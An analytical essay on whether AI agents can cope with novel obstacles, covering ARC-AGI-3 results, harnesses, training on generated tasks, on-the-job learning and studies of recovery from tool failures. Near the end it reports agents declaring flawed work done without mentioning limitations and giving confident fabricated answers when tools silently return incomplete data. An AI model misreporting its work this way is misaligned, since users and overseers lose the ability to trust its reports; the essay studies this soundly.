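OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the first jump in scores on ARC-AGI-1 because they reason at length before answering. Language models that answered without working through the problem did badly however large they became, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that this was still true in March 2026.

Reasoning explains less of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Under the Standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. But under Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". Much of the extra reasoning under Standard may have gone into working out again what the model had understood a few moves earlier.

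The software around a model, called a harness, can make an even larger difference. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that outside researchers had built. In another, it scored 0% both ways. The researchers had designed their harnesses around three public games, so the paper presents the uneven results as evidence that hand-made strategies don't carry over to other games. NVIDIA (2026) later reported raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with its own harness. That result was on the public games, which the foundation considers too easy and too well known to count.

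Some harnesses have done well on games their builders could not see. ARC Prize gave its first mid-year award to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so anything the agent learned about a game, it learned while playing. However, one selected entry switched to RL-trained weights after six hours. Frieder credits the result to many design choices working together.

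GPT-6's memory settings can't account for all of its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard set-up, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6, scored 7.8% in July, apparently with a similarly minimal set-up. The model itself had improved a great deal. It might have become better at adapting in general, or OpenAI might have trained it on many similar games.

### What the organisers say about training on similar puzzles

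The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can prepare a model for the first two versions of the benchmark. The developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. With that much practice, a model has little or no need to adapt during the test. The organisers believe this has happened with the leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

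Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which colour each number stood for. Yet the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This shows that ARC data was well represented in what the model had learned, but not how much of the score came from practice.

A result from the 2026 competition suggests the same thing. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The previous year's winning score, on the private puzzles, was 24%. Because the model is so small and had no pre-training on the web, its score presumably comes mainly from training on puzzles.

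For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to block this route. It made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and different in kind. It also screened out near-duplicates by checking whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both games. But a company could still generate thousands of its own games in the same format to train on. The paper calls this domain-specific overfitting, and the foundation tries to discount it on the official leaderboard. Since the leading companies publish little about their training tasks, outsiders can't tell how much GPT-6 or its rivals benefited from this.

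This explanation is also a problem for the adaptation view. Chollet designed ARC so that practice would not help, and he advised against benchmark tasks for which developers can generate data at will. If the organisers are right, developers covered the space of puzzles so densely that their models needed little adaptation. The coverage view predicts the same for other kinds of obstacle. It is unclear whether real-world obstacles are as easy to generate as grid puzzles, whose answers a program can check.

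### Proofs as evidence about novelty

Recent results in mathematics are hard to describe as repeats of cases covered in training, because nobody had found these proofs before. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much quantum computers can gain over ordinary ones. Its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). Months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks.

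Some of the proofs may only combine known techniques, which would make each one a new instance of a known type. But discounting the proofs for this reason would also mean discounting most of the novelty in practical work. If "prove a statement with existing tools" counts as one type, then "get a program running on a server" should too, and the colleague who deletes files is only another instance of it.

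The better objection is that mathematics tolerates failed attempts unusually well. A failed proof wastes only computing time, and a proof checker can identify a good one. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten thousand independent attempts succeeds is over 99.99%, while an agent with a single try has a 99.9% chance of failing. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to find its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That is about a century of agent time. Mathematics also meets the two conditions that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper sets for automating a field: the model has good knowledge of the subject, and the field supplies exact feedback on what is correct.

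On ARC-AGI-3, every wasted move lowers the score, and GPT-6 Astra still did better than most people, so the reply about unlimited retries doesn't account for all the evidence. But the games are simple in other ways. Their rules never change, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect, so a model can build a simulation of the game and test its plans there. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

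### Whether a low score predicts practical failure

Chollet wanted benchmarks to establish their validity by measuring how well scores predict success at real tasks. He acknowledged in 2019 that ARC's validity had not been established this way, and that hopes for the benchmark might prove as mistaken as the old hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* asserts that the games make "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents", namely handling novelty and ambiguity, planning and adapting. This argument rests on resemblance, and nobody seems to have published a correlation between ARC-AGI-3 scores and results on practical agent benchmarks.

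Individual cases suggest that a low score is a poor predictor of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol proved an open conjecture and finished the game Pokémon FireRed, but scored so low on ARC-AGI-3 that its developers were puzzled. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. Once the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history, its score tripled, and it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

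DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a similar case. It does very well on standard agent benchmarks, but ARC Prize lists it at 3.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in September and 5.8% for the October version. Part of the gap may again come from the set-up, because the listed scores weren't all obtained with the same one.

Even a model's score on one ARC benchmark does not reliably predict its score on the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

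A defender of Chollet's view could reasonably answer that agent benchmarks consist largely of familiar kinds of work, so a model whose training covers that work well can do well on them without adapting much. On this view, a weak link between game scores and agent benchmark scores is to be expected. To test the view properly, researchers would have to compare how models with high and low game scores handle new types of practical obstacles. Tests of practical autonomy come closer to this than office tasks or games do.

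High scores are hard to interpret too. An agent that tries each key, writes down what changed and tests a guess may be following a learned routine, which would work on an unfamiliar server only if the server also gave quick, accurate feedback. And now that several models score above 97%, ARC-AGI-3 can hardly rank the leaders. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Those tasks may be a good test of scientific ability, but an agent whose files keep disappearing needs to suspect that somebody is deleting them more than it needs a new idea.

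## The view that many real situations cannot be rehearsed

An agent could learn to suspect a colleague who keeps deleting its files if it met enough such colleagues in training, but nobody can reset a real colleague to repeat the situation. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that the difficulty of repeating situations like this limits what current training can teach.

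Reinforcement learning needs a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Patel argues that it also needs what he calls grindability, meaning a replayable environment that always responds the same way. For coding, a company can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository with a missing feature. But it can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. The result of a purchase is easy to check, so the obstacle to training here is the lack of a replayable environment.

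Replay matters because current training needs so much practice. Patel estimates that during training, models learn about a millionth as much as a person would from the same amount of experience. People can't replay elections either, but a good campaigner learns a lot from a few of them. The argument therefore applies to today's training methods, and it would be much weaker if someone found a way for models to learn from a handful of attempts.

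### Businesses, court cases and elections

A company can at least copy a shop's website. Patel's harder examples are building a business, winning a court case, trading profitably for a day and helping a candidate win an election.

A founder whose company fails can't return to the starting state, because the money is gone and the customers remember the failure. Parallel attempts don't help much, because 64 agents founding the same company at once would compete with one another, and none would face a single founder's situation. In a court case, the other side's lawyers adapt to the agent's arguments, and the verdict may take years. An election gives one result after months of campaigning, and by the next one the voters and opponents have changed.

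Day trading is different because the result arrives within hours, and a company can replay old prices as often as it likes. But recorded prices don't react to the agent's trades, and a strategy that worked last year may fail once other traders have noticed it. Patel points out that learning in environments that change over time and can't be reset is an open problem in reinforcement learning.

Rare and late rewards also make it hard to find out what worked. Suppose one campaign strategy wins 10% of difficult races and another wins 12%. Telling them apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) takes about 3,800 races with each strategy. No candidate will run in that many elections, though a company could run that many attempts in a software environment.

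One reply is to simulate the customers and voters too. Patel discusses a speculative version that he calls dreaming, in which a model builds practice environments from what it encounters at work and trains in them. His precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a novice human if each had two hours to learn an unfamiliar Atari game. It learns this quickly by playing dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. Patel admits that the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

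Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that many tasks cannot be simulated. Information about what customers want doesn't exist until someone offers them the product and they choose. Greater sample efficiency wouldn't help, because there is nothing yet to learn from. Reed compares preparing for such tasks to spending weeks on a plan for the board game Twilight Imperium and finding it worthless a few minutes into a twelve-hour game.

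The view seems too strong as a claim about practice in general. Law students learn from mock trials with invented facts, even though no mock trial predicts a real verdict. A simulated market could teach an agent to cope with a supplier who pulls out or a rival who cuts prices. The bigger danger is that the agent learns what the simulation rewards rather than what works in reality. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and software is easier to grade than a political campaign.

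### Has computer use progressed slowly?

Patel arrived at the replay condition by asking why computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, had progressed much more slowly than coding and mathematics even though it is easy to check. He mentions other possible causes, such as the shortage of good visual data in pre-training, but thinks people underrate the lack of replayable environments.

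Computer use is no longer a good example of slow progress. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents on short desktop tasks, OpenAI's success rate rose from 47.3% with GPT-5.2 to 75.0% with GPT-5.4, past the human score of 72.4%, DevStyler reports. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that three models scored 98% on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

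Models have also learned to do longer tasks, though less completely. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. When it appeared in June, the best model fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. On later releases of the test, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial-credit score of 72.6%, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 89.3% for its own model.

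These figures exaggerate the improvement somewhat, though progress within a year has still been fast. The scores come from different releases of the benchmark, and Anthropic's table gives GPT-6 Astra 79.5%, about seven points more than OpenAI had reported for the same model on an earlier release. Partial credit also hides many unfinished tasks. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but only 41.7% for full completion, on a modified version of the tasks. Dong (2026) also found a lower score in *OSWorld-Pro*, which judges agents by their progress through a task's subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% there, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

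The gains in computer use make Patel's premise out of date but don't refute his argument. He predicted that computer use would improve a great deal once models could code well enough to build accurate copies of common applications. Outsiders can't tell whether training on such copies caused the gains. If it did, the gains support the replay condition. If they came from better vision or pre-training, replay mattered less than he thought.

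A copy of a website also leaves out how the real site's owner reacts to an agent. XLANG Lab built its own versions of 31 web services partly to avoid the blocks that real sites put up against bots. An agent that practises on such a copy learns to use the checkout page, but not what to do when a real shop blocks it as a bot.

### An earlier form of the worry

Patel's argument would matter less if practice in replayable settings made agents good at everything else. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason to doubt this, which he called the hard paths hypothesis: few environments, even complex ones that combine many tasks, lead training straightforwardly towards general intelligence. The opposing easy paths hypothesis is that many do.

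Ngo distinguishes how much better a general agent would score in an environment than a narrow one from whether training can reach the general agent through small improvements. With halted installations, for example, training may settle on memorised fixes if each fix raises the score immediately and the first steps towards a general method don't, even if that method would eventually score best. On this hypothesis, a very demanding environment can still produce only narrow skill.

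Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time they got a system that was good at that game and little else. He argues that human evolution doesn't show that environments suitable for evolving general intelligence are common, because any beings who can ask the question will find that their own environment was suitable, however rare such environments are. He suspects that most animal species, even if given as many neurons as we have without the extra energy use or weight, would evolve better narrow skills but never develop science.

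The hypothesis looks weaker now than it did in 2020. Language models start with broad human knowledge, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to build general abilities from nothing. The same models now prove theorems, write software and operate spreadsheets. In 2020, Ngo thought that GPT-3's success with language, arguably without an ability to reason, was the same kind of evidence as the chess programs, though weaker. That argument is harder to make about current models. However, companies have also trained their models on mathematics, software and office work, so success at these tasks doesn't show that practicing them would make a model good at politics.

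### The dilemma about learning on the job

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) discusses the environments AI companies were paying for at the time to teach models to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. The essay argues that either models will soon be able to learn such skills on the job, in which case training them beforehand is pointless, or they won't, in which case human-level AI is not near.

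One answer is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that a human worker doesn't need one training programme to recognise macrophages as a particular laboratory prepares them and another for the next small task.

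Some defenders of the companies' approach say it only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that a company with this plan would have no need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

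The dilemma leaves out the possibility that practising beforehand enables a model to learn on the job, which is close to what Amodei told Patel about Slack. In that case, the environments would be useful even if the particular skills they teach were not. The other half of the dilemma has more support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. This result would be expected if models lack workplace-specific skill, though they may have fallen short for other reasons.

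### Learning within a long session

Models may not need to change their weights to learn on the job. An employee can take six months to become useful, and a model might hold that much experience in its context, the text and images it can draw on while working. Models already learn much more efficiently within a session than in training.

Models are also getting better at using long contexts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving details from inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for its predecessor. In OpenAI's coding tool, the model can also keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier content.

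Patel objects that this kind of memory grows with everything the model sees. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token takes up about 320 kilobytes of working memory. He puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, so a video of six months of full-time work would take roughly a billion tokens and 320 terabytes. Text records would be far smaller, and newer designs compress what they store, but a model that only accumulates records has not formed the intuitions that a person gets from experience. Amodei has remarked that models may do worse with longer contexts than they trained on, which Patel takes as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones.

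He doubts that notes can solve the problem. In his analogy, a student tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another student who has never played. He may be underrating notes, since Claude Fable 5.2 did well on ARC-AGI-3 while carrying forward only its own notes, although those games are simple.

### Training that continues at work

If a session isn't enough, developers could keep training the model in the environment where it's used. In *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) present ACuRL, a system that does this for a single application without human examples. They started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained to operate computers.

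The agent first explores the application freely and looks through documents collected from the web. GPT-5 then uses these records to write 256 practice tasks. The agent attempts them, and a second model judges each attempt by comparing the state of the software before and after and looking for evidence in the screenshots. This model agreed with human judges on 93.7% of 288 sampled attempts. A version of GRPO then updates the agent's weights.

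After each of three rounds, GPT-5 writes new tasks based on the agent's results. It makes easy tasks harder and sets moderately difficult ones in new situations. It breaks the hardest into smaller tasks, because an agent learns nothing from tasks it never completes. When the team kept the first round's tasks throughout, the agent's final success rate on the presentation program Impress was 32.6% instead of 40.7%.

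The table shows success rates after the third round. Its last column gives the average for the five agents that had trained on one of the other applications.

| Application | Before training | After training on it | After training on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (presentations) | 31.1% | 40.7% | 32.8% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 6.5% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| Writer (documents) | 10.8% | 15.6% | 12.5% |
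| Thunderbird (email) | 35.5% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 10.8% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 17.2% | 24.2% | 18.0% |

Agents gained about 11 percentage points on average in the application they trained on and about 3 in the others. Most of what they learned was therefore specific to one application, which is consistent with Patel's view, but learning it didn't make them worse at the others.

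Learning several applications in a row worked less well. An agent trained on Impress, then KAlgebra, then Calc had the best average over all six applications, at 24.7%. But it scored 6.6% on Calc, the program it had just trained on, compared with 6.5% for the untrained model. A larger model might do better, since a small one that starts this low has few successes to learn from.

ACuRL still depends on replay. Every attempt runs in its own isolated copy of a Linux computer, and setting up fresh copies for a training step takes five to ten minutes. The method could help an agent master an unfamiliar program that its employer can install a hundred times, but not handle the employer's lawsuit, which can't be copied and rerun.

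On-policy self-distillation, which Patel considers promising, doesn't require repeated attempts. After a long session, developers train the original model to match the predictions it makes with the whole session in its context. This moves what the model learned during the session into its weights. The method gives the model a correction at every token instead of one score at the end, and it needs no grader.

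But it can pass on only what the model worked out in the session, including its mistakes. In Artificial Analysis' office tests, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. An agent that doesn't notice an error can't pass on a lesson from it unless someone points the error out. In Patel's sketch of late 2027, a user does this roughly, by giving a thumbs up or down after a week of work. He also notes that learning from users has so far needed huge numbers of them. The coding tool Cursor, for example, learns which suggested edits people accept from over 400 million requests a day.

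Reed doubts that an AI company could perfect such methods in isolation, because it would need a wide range of real problems to find out which method learns best. In December 2025, Patel expected early versions within a year and human-level learning on the job in another five to ten years.

### An agent able to start

Patel's hopes for learning on the job depend on reinforcement learning having already worked to some degree. An agent can learn from real work only if someone is willing to give it the work and it sometimes succeeds. He grants that training on checkable tasks produces such an agent, one that can "get its bearings" on an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and keep going when it hits a roadblock, even on projects outside the training distribution. He expects it to then move into neighbouring kinds of work as it gains experience.

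This is a large concession about obstacles, because Patel's examples of what training can't supply are Lyndon Johnson's skill at politics and Elon Musk's at building a rocket company, and an agent needs neither skill to get past a missing permission. An agent might register a company, open a bank account and repair the website each time it broke, and still fail because nobody wanted the product. His argument therefore bears more on how well agents will do at such work than on how soon they will get stuck. Among obstacles, it applies most directly to those that other people create on purpose, such as an opposing lawyer's objections or a shop's changing defences against bots.

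## The view that a learned troubleshooting routine is enough

Patel grants that trained agents can try different strategies when a plan fails. On the fourth view, that skill is all they need for most obstacles. A mechanic can often find out why an unfamiliar car won't start because the same method for finding faults works on different cars. Similarly, training environments would need only enough variety to teach a troubleshooting method, and the agent wouldn't have to invent a new approach for each obstacle.

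### One failure from start to finish

Suppose again that an agent has to install a data-analysis program on a server. This time the installer finishes normally, but something is wrong. A full troubleshooting routine might go like this:

1. Notice the failure. The agent tries the program on a small file and gets an empty table.
2. Read the message. The program's log contains a warning that a library for reading compressed files failed to load.
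3. Reproduce it. The agent runs the program again and gets the same warning, so a passing glitch is unlikely.
4. Isolate the cause. An uncompressed file works. Loading the library by itself fails. The fault is therefore in the library, not in the program or the data.
5. Consult the documentation. The program needs version 3 of the library, and the server has version 2.
6. Try an alternative. The agent lacks permission to upgrade the library for the whole server, so it installs version 3 in its own account.
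7. Verify. The program now prints a full table, and its totals match ones the agent worked out separately.
8. Undo or change the plan. A backup script that uses the same account has started to crash, because it needs version 2. The agent removes the new library and reinstalls it in a sealed-off folder that only the data-analysis program uses.

The same steps would work for a database that rejects a query or a web form that won't accept a date. But some steps leave far more to the agent than others. Running a command twice is mechanical, whereas isolating a cause requires the agent to think of possible causes.

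Part of the routine may also be in the software around the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes recovery handlers that developers add to this software. One Google plugin retries a failed tool up to three times and provides guidance on reflecting about the error. An agent's ability to recover may therefore come partly from ordinary programming.

### Why rewards favour a procedure over remembered fixes

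Suppose training has 10,000 episodes, each with one failure, and there are 1,000 equally common types of failure. The model practices the fix for any one type in about 10 episodes, while reading the error message helps in nearly all 10,000.

When an attempt succeeds, training also reinforces the useless commands around the fix. Over thousands of episodes, these commands appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so their effects roughly cancel. Reading the error message is more common in successful attempts, whatever the problem was, so its reinforcement adds up.

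An agent that memorises 200 of the fixes solves 20% of the tasks. If a routine works on half the types of failure, an agent would have to memorise more than 500 fixes to beat it. This argument works only if the failures are varied, because with only 20 types an agent could easily memorise every fix and beat the routine. Even with varied failures, training could settle on memorised fixes if they raise the score sooner, as Ngo warned. Language models have a head start on learning the routine, because their training data includes many manuals and forum threads in which people troubleshoot.

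An agent also has to recall a fix at the right moment. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep written lessons from past failures. When the agents could always see the lessons, they applied them even when the failure was absent, and removing the lessons improved performance. The team's system shows the agent a lesson only after detecting a matching failure. These lessons were text rather than trained weights, but the results suggest that even an agent with many fixes needs the first steps of the routine.

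Some developers build environments with this kind of variety. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, turned programming problems into 13,000 environments with unfamiliar tools. In one, the agent must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list, inspecting only one position at a time. The instructions leave out examples of how the tools behave, a wrong call returns an error message, and only a correct final answer earns a reward. Training in these environments raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a customer-service benchmark by 8.7 points. The team attributes the gain to transferable ways of interacting with tools, and better recovery may account for only part of it.

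### The history of learning to learn

Researchers were training networks to learn within a task well before language models became agents. *RL²* (2016) used a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next. The network plays several episodes of the same unfamiliar task in a row, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps its memory between episodes, and the training system updates its weights only afterwards. Because the reward counts all the episodes together, the network can increase its total by using the early ones to find out how the task works.

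In meta-reinforcement learning, the network's weights come to hold a general way of learning, while its memory holds what it has found out about the current task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these as slow learning and fast adaptation.

OpenAI found something similar in robotics. Engineers had long used domain randomisation, which means training robots in simulations with randomly varied friction, weights and lighting so that the real world would look like one more variation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, using software that kept generating harder variations. The real hand solved the cube, and control networks with a memory showed clear signs of meta-learning at test time, meaning that they seemed to adjust to the physics they encountered.

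DeepMind trained AdA with meta-reinforcement learning on a vast space of simulated tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared it with people on 30 handmade tasks that it hadn't trained on. Both improved with repeated tries, and on most tasks AdA improved about as fast as the people or faster.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, brought the method to language models. Their agent, based on the small open model Qwen3-4B, gets up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting state. After a failed attempt it writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next one. For pass-or-fail scores $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, training in effect maximises the expected value of

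$$R_1+0.6\,R_2+0.36\,R_3$$

The trial ends at the first success, so a failed first attempt earns some credit if it reveals something that makes the second attempt work.

Given three attempts, the agent solved 74.4% of Minesweeper boards, against 55.1% for the best agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. On a simulated shopping site, it succeeded 89.1% of the time, against 75.2%. It also did better on kinds of household task that were absent from training, such as cooling an object and putting it away (81.0% against 58.1%). But on the first attempt it did worse at both Minesweeper (44.1% against 52.0%) and shopping (67.8% against 73.4%), apparently because it had learned to use early attempts to gather information, which helps only if it gets another attempt.

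### New ability or greater reliability

A higher success rate can mean that an agent solves problems it never could before, or that it solves the same problems more often. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tried to separate the two by varying the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of rounds of interaction in each attempt, $T$.

They ran each problem $n=64$ times with at most $T$ rounds and counted the successes, $c$. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is then

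$$\text{pass}@(k,T)=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of the 64 runs succeed, the measure is about 6% for one attempt and 100% for 64. It shows how reliable the agent is when $k$ is small, and whether the agent can solve the problem at all when $k$ is large. Raising $T$ shows what extra interaction adds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director first, so one search isn't enough however often it tries.

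The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. A second copy learned to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The results below are for 100 new questions like the one about the director, with up to five rounds each.

| Model | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.3% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81% |
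| Imitation | – | 73% |

Reinforcement learning showed an advantage only when agents were allowed more attempts. In earlier work on mathematics without tools, the advantage of trained models had shrunk as attempts increased. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with tools gives agents new abilities.

The evidence for this is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained one didn't, and failed one that the untrained one solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a question, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all 64 about half the time. The team itself thinks training shifted the model towards strategies it already used occasionally, and mainly improved how it reasoned about what it found.

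The contrast with imitation is stronger. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model didn't, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation-trained model used about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 after reinforcement learning. This variety matters for troubleshooting because an agent can't try an alternative if it always comes up with the same approach.

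### What training does to recovery

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery directly, which Zhai and colleagues didn't do, in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They used the same measure as Zhai and colleagues on Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training, putting both versions in identical situations and comparing their next actions. The two tasks were programming problems and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes.

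In ordinary situations, the trained model chose the better action 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% in FrozenLake. When the researchers made the preceding action a mistake, those rates rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After these mistakes, the trained model finished 38.5% of the programming problems, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model, and 51.3% of the FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6%.

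This is the most direct evidence for the view that a learned routine is enough. Training taught the model to recover from mistakes without making it better at avoiding them. But recovery takes extra steps, so the benefit depends on how many steps the model is allowed. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| Task | Step budget | Untrained | Ordinary RL | RL with varied budgets |
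|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | quarter | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| FrozenLake | full | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming | quarter | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Programming | full | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool calls | quarter | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Tool calls | full | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries | quarter | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Database queries | full | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Ordinary training gave no advantage when the model had a quarter of the steps, even though its instructions included the number of steps left. The team's remedy, shown in the last column, was to vary the budget during training. The model could have been more careful when it had few steps, but it learned to do that only after practising with short budgets. This seems to reflect the range of budgets covered in training more than a general ability to adjust.

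The mistakes in this experiment were wrong moves by the agent, but tool failures are closer to what an agent meets on a real server. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, applied domain randomisation to tool failures. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tool-use examples with added typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading descriptions, but no tools that failed when called. In the test, the model's first tool call always returned an error, such as a timeout or a rejected login.

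The model trained on altered examples was about 41% accurate under these errors, compared with 37% for the original model and 32% for a model trained on clean examples, so the clean training seems to have done some harm. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. The model trained on altered examples gave up less often after an error, but it also made somewhat more wrong calls. Under their scoring, an agent gets full credit for repeating the correct call whatever the error was, so one that responded to a rejected login by trying again would seem to have recovered. The model may therefore have carried over a willingness to retry rather than any skill at finding causes.

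Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) designed the tasks in *Bench2Robust* so that the right response to a tool problem varies. In some tasks a retry can work, in others the agent has to switch to a different tool, and in the rest nothing will work and it should stop. In their harsh main setting, each tool call had a 40% chance of failing or returning bad data, with at most five such faults per task. They trained Qwen3-4B on online-shop customer service and tested it on 402 new tasks from the same domain.

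| Set-up | Success with failing tools |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.4% |
| Untrained, with notes about the tools | 36.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, with notes | 40.8% |

With working tools, the untrained model solved 64.3% of tasks. The notes listed which tools could replace which, how often runs had recovered from each error, and some rules for when to retry or stop. They helped more than twice as much as the training. On airline tasks, training alone added only 2.7 points. Both results count against the idea that a general routine is enough, at least for a small model. But the model also had the notes during training, which reduced its need to learn what they contained.

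These gains may be modest partly because a model usually learns very little from a failed attempt about where it went wrong. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns each failed attempt into a new exercise by adding a simulated diagnosis of the error and having the model try several ways of continuing. This raised the error recovery rate of Qwen3-8B by 5.7 points.

### Where agents depart from the routine

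The routine can fail at its first step, because some failures produce no error message. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and a web server, and made tools fail in nine ways. Every task could still be solved another way. Across 2,100 runs, the models' success rates ranged from 19% for the small Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4.

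When the system denied access to a file, the models found another route only 7% of the time, but they admitted failure in 78% of runs. Incomplete data was more dangerous, leading to a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a sales table from a tool that seemed to work, so it had nothing to troubleshoot and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

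Much of what the agents lacked was a habit of checking. Adding a second, stronger model to watch for trouble, and code to check answers against the tools' output, raised correct answers across the four models from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

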